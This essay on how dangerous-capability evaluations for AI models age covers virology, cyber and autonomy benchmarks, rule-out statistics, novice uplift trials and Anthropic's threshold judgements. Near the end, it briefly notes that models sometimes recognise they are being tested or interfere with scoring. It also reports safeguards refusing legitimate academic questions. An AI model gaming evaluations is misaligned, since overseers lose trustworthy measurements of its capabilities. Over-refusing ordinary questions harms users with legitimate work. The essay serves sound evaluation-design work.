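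Predicting wider effects requires evidence from more than one kind of task. Burnham suggests keeping two very different tests secret, such as one of routine office work and one of video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together, which would be some evidence of general improvement. But he concedes that a developer might happen to have bought training material resembling one of the tests, and Adamczewski doubts that success at an unfamiliar video game would show how well a model could do a temporary office job.

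## Tests for dangerous capabilities: how they have aged and how to make them last

Before releasing a model, an AI developer may have to decide whether certain dangerous tasks are still beyond what machines can do. Dangerous-capability evaluations cover three main areas. In biology, usually together with chemistry, developers test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In cybersecurity, they test whether it could break into computer systems, and in autonomy, they test whether it could carry out long technical projects by itself, especially AI research. If a model does badly enough, the developer can rule out the danger for now and release it with lighter safeguards.

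### Why passing settles less than failing

Anthropic publishes its thresholds, so its decisions are fairly easy to follow. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. For AI research, Anthropic looks at whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the company's own pace of progress, and whether a model comes close to replacing its researchers, particularly the senior ones.

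A test can help rule out a dangerous capability only while models fail it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model with a low score on their test of hazardous knowledge probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order. Once a model passes, its developer no longer has this evidence of safety and must decide what to do with the model without proof that it is dangerous.

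Anthropic reached that point in 2025. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 describes a long series of biological tests, after which the company could not rule out that the model had reached ASL-3, roughly the level it now calls CB-1. It therefore released the model with the safeguards planned for that level. Anthropic still finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, but treats its strongest models as if they do. Their safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests, limits on who can get an exemption, and protection against model theft.

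Acting on a false alarm also has a downside, because safeguards can block legitimate questions. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, made it refuse some of the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

### Biology: a test that models had passed before it came out

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, such as working out why an experiment failed. Many include images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

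Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. The table shows the models' scores. Some models have two scores because Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026 to suit newer models.

| Model | Date | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% | 55% |
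| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 58% |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, a web summary of that model's system card. When the VCT came out, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, twice the experts'. If a test's lifetime ends when a model beats the experts, the VCT's lifetime was zero. It never ruled out dangerous capabilities in the leading models of its time, although it could still do so for weaker models.

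The VCT has also become a poor way to rank the best models, even though they still miss about two-fifths of the questions. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the original version and lower on the updated one, but Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. Scores have barely moved since April 2026, which could mean that the questions models still miss are very hard, that some have faulty answers, or that recent models have improved mostly in other ways.

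Developers still report scores on the VCT. The Beam report, from November 2026, uses the 107 questions that don't need images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also includes a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

Anthropic's other automated tests for CB-1 are ageing too. On two long virology tasks, it considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It plans to drop a third test, about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, even though models still fail it. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, far below even the lower of the two levels of concern. But Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores show much about whether a design would work in reality.

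WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) quickly lost its value as a source of reassurance. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and guessing scores 25%. When Li and colleagues published it in March 2024, the open model Yi-34B scored 76.3% on the biology questions and 45.8% on the cybersecurity ones. Zephyr-7B, small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 65.5% on biology. Few people would have considered Zephyr-7B a serious biological threat, so even at the start, a high score was weak evidence of danger.

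Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to measure unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose particular knowledge. This use has probably aged better. Their unlearning method reduced Yi-34B's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, and its score on a general exam by about four points. A low score might only mean that the model has stopped revealing what it knows, so they trained a simple program to find the answers in the model's internal numbers. The program did only slightly better than guessing.

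### Cybersecurity: newer tests and restricted access

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which teams look for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately flawed system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested, solving 17.5% of the tasks without help. Models solved only tasks that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into smaller steps, so that testers could see partial progress on tasks that models could not yet solve.

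By November 2026 Anthropic was presenting its cyber results with two other tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 two months earlier. On CVE Rediscovery, a test of rediscovering known security flaws, the score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, which leaves no room for another gain of that size.

Comparisons between companies are loose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, but each company's score comes from a different set of tasks.

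Anthropic doesn't claim that the model is harmless, so it no longer needs these tests to show that. It offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, and everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards. The tests are still useful for tracking progress and for choosing how strict those safeguards should be.

### Autonomy: running out of long tasks

METR measures autonomy with time horizons. It times skilled people on software tasks, records which tasks a model completes, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes.

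Setting an upper bound on a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January but admitted that even the new version had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't believe the model was as capable as the top of that range implied, but it had too few long tasks to show otherwise.

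In April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR's confidence intervals would be too wide to show that Claude Mythos Preview was better than Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview then became the first model with a time horizon above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. If a model completes three out of five tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR called measurements in this range unstable and stopped giving precise figures for them. It could still show that a model's horizon was at least 16 hours, but it could no longer set an upper limit such as 20 or 50 hours.

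The measure has other weaknesses that matter if a developer uses it as a threshold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

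The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR averaged the times of people who succeeded and treated the averages as exact. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured as 16 hours could really be 7 or 37. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a developer can trust the trend more than a rule such as "safe below 16 hours".

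On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

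The longer tasks again left some room to measure stronger models, but perhaps not for long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, horizons will grow tenfold in a year, and METR will need tasks that take a person more than ten weeks.

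Anthropic's most concrete tests of AI research have also saturated. In its August 2026 risk report, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because of this saturation. It now bases that judgement on how fast its research is going and whether a model could replace its staff, both of which are harder to measure than performance on a test.

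### What fifty failures rule out

Suppose a model fails all of 50 independent tasks. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The model's true success rate might be as high as about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives almost the same limit. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

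A 6% success rate can be dangerous if attackers can try again. Twenty independent attempts would give them about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying is easy when a program can check immediately whether a break-in has worked, and much harder when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. The acceptable success rate therefore depends on the kind of harm.

The tasks must also be independent. Fifty tasks made up of ten groups of five near-copies could provide little more evidence than ten independent tasks, and a model that fails ten independent tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

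Even a careful test can rule out a capability only for the model, harness and budget tested. The next table shows how the 5.8% limit would change if a better harness added one unit of log-odds and a newer model added two. These are modest assumptions, since OpenAI's models gained about three units on ARC-AGI-3 between May and July 2026.

| Change since the test | Gain in log-odds | Highest compatible success rate |
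|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.8% |
| Better harness | 1 | 14% |
| Newer model | 2 | 31% |
| Both | 3 | 55% |

The true rate could be far lower. If it started at 0.01%, the same two changes would raise it to only 0.2%. An evaluator can't tell from fifty failures whether a model is almost able to do the tasks or nowhere near.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how long a rule-out lasts. If a developer will accept a success rate of up to 20% and the best models gain half a unit of log-odds a month, the 5.8% limit reaches 20% after 2.8 months. If outsiders can also find a harness worth one unit, the rule-out lasts only about three and a half weeks. For a single released model, only the harness matters, because the model doesn't change. A claim that no model can do the tasks has to allow for both better harnesses and better models.

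### Testing people instead of models

A more direct approach is to give people access to a model and see whether they can do more with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for stages of making a virus. They worked without instruction from staff, and the assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

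The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models also made no statistically significant difference to any single task among all participants. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

This result weakens any direct inference from test scores to danger. Participants could use o3, which had scored twice as high as expert virologists on the VCT, and Hong and colleagues had turned off the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. Models often suggested incorrect materials or DNA sequences, and a beginner may not notice these mistakes. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

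But the trial can't show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Since only nine people finished the three tasks, the success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate. With the internet group at 6.6%, that would put the true rate with models between about 1.6% and 17%. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

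Other results suggest some benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it suggests that an average effect much larger than 2.6-fold was unlikely for these participants and models.

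Most of the models were about a year and a half old by December 2026. The participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Two-fifths of the participants who had models never uploaded an image, so more experienced users might have learned more from the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate the worst case.

Anthropic runs smaller exercises with people who already have expertise. In one for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs, each working with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion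 thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this because every team used it.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-funded attackers. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 also fell short.

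*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence. Teams using the model had 16 hours to write research plans, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's plan, with this model or an earlier one, had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers with little relevance to the problem.

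Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't explain what results would have changed it. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in what they can do. He writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

The doubt is reasonable. Anthropic's case depends on weaknesses such as poor judgement and a lack of original ideas, and its staff found that better prompts and harnesses partly made up for some of these weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. An attacker may find an improvement that the testers missed. The expert panels are also small. Of the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. With so few ratings, the effect of even a large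 change in the model could be hard to distinguish from the effect of using different experts.

Repeating the exercises still offers some protection. If graders estimate that one model saves eight days and the next saves 15, testers can see the trend before the feasibility scores rise. They are more likely to miss a jump that comes from a new way of using an existing model, because Anthropic does most of this testing around a release.

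Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic more strongly about AI research. A few days before his review, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's criterion is a sustained factor of 2. The estimate is too close to that to show whether the threshold has been crossed, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated it as crossed.

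### Designing tests that age more slowly

Many tests in this field began with something models of the time got wrong. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, it makes more sense to begin with the harm and work out which step stops people from causing it. If a model fails at that step, the result is reassuring whatever else the model can do.

The record supports this idea but shows that designers can easily choose the wrong step. Li and colleagues started from detailed accounts of how attacks might happen, yet WMDP tests knowledge, and the novice trial suggests that more than a lack of knowledge held beginners back. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is closer to the harm because it concerns the scarce expert whom a team can't do without. Measuring that requires panels of specialists, which are expensive and slow, and their ratings are partly subjective. Testers also can't let anyone complete the real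 task, so they have to guess at some of the last steps. And an attacker may choose a route the designers never considered.

Adjustable difficulty lets testers add harder tasks of the same kind when models master the old ones, as MirrorCode's designers do with larger programs. METR's January 2026 collection was already short of hard tasks, and the November update made measurement possible again. But each longer task requires more hours from skilled people, and if nobody completes it, METR has to estimate how long it would take. Making a task longer may also make it less relevant, because the ability to write a program that takes ten weeks isn't necessarily a better measure of danger than the ability to carry out a two-day break-in.

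A low score is more convincing when testers have tried hard to bring out a model's full ability. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Among other problems, that version may have given worse scientific advice. These problems slightly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the results.

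Scores also depend on how much time and how many tokens a model is given. On a test of designing RNA sequences, models had two hours of computer time and a million tokens. In a second run, they had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because all three changed together, the result doesn't show which one helped, but it does show that the model could do better than it did in the first run. Testers could report scores at several budgets, which would show whether performance was still rising when they stopped. This is expensive and may exaggerate what a typical attacker could achieve. The exaggeration matters less when a developer is trying to rule out a dangerous capability, because it needs to know what the most capable attackers it is worried about could do.

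Secret items guard against contamination. The RNA test uses unpublished sequences, so Anthropic is confident that its models haven't seen them. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, which is some evidence that the public set measured the right knowledge. It is still unclear whether secrecy delays saturation, but secret tests are harder for outsiders to check. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because private tests had held back research on reducing the risk.

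Updating a test's questions can make it hard to compare new scores with old ones. VCT scores changed by up to four points when Anthropic updated only how it ran the test. Testers can give some models both the old and new versions, as Anthropic did, to see how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

Testers need to protect the scoring as much as the questions. Anthropic says the automatic scoring on its DNA test may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not. Rejecting workable approaches is the worse error when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, because it makes a capable model look safe. Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test or interfere with it, so testers should prevent the model from accessing the scoring program and read a sample of its transcripts. Expert review catches some of these problems, but reviewers need time and may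 disagree.

Warning levels below the main threshold would give developers time to prepare. Anthropic already does something similar without a formal level. It restricted access to the more sensitive biology abilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it judged that both models fell short of CB-2. Developers could define warning levels by progress through smaller steps, like those in Cybench and the novice trial. Announcing the levels in advance, with the safeguard each one triggers, would answer Mowshowitz's question about which numbers matter.

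A warning level can also be set so low that models routinely exceed it. Anthropic calls a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. The leading models have been above that since the test came out, so another notable score gives the company almost no new information. Levels set too high bring back the original problem, and developers under commercial pressure may prefer them.

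A result that rules out a dangerous capability covers only the model, harness and budget tested, so it should have an expiry date. The developer would state those conditions and when it will repeat the test. The novice trial shows why keeping to such a schedule is difficult. It ended in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. A trial of that size for every model would be out of date before it finished. A workable schedule would run quick automated tests on each release and save human trials for large advances. Anthropic already skips some of its most demanding tests for models that don't advance the frontier, but this depends on the quick tests detecting large advances.

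Developers also need a rule for what happens when a result expires. They could assume that the model has the capability until a new test shows otherwise, which is close to what Anthropic does with CB-1. This would hinder biologists and security staff with legitimate work, unless the developer had a good way to vet them. Expiry dates would help least with models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them. To rule out a capability in such a model, the developer would have to allow from the start for years of improvements in harnesses.
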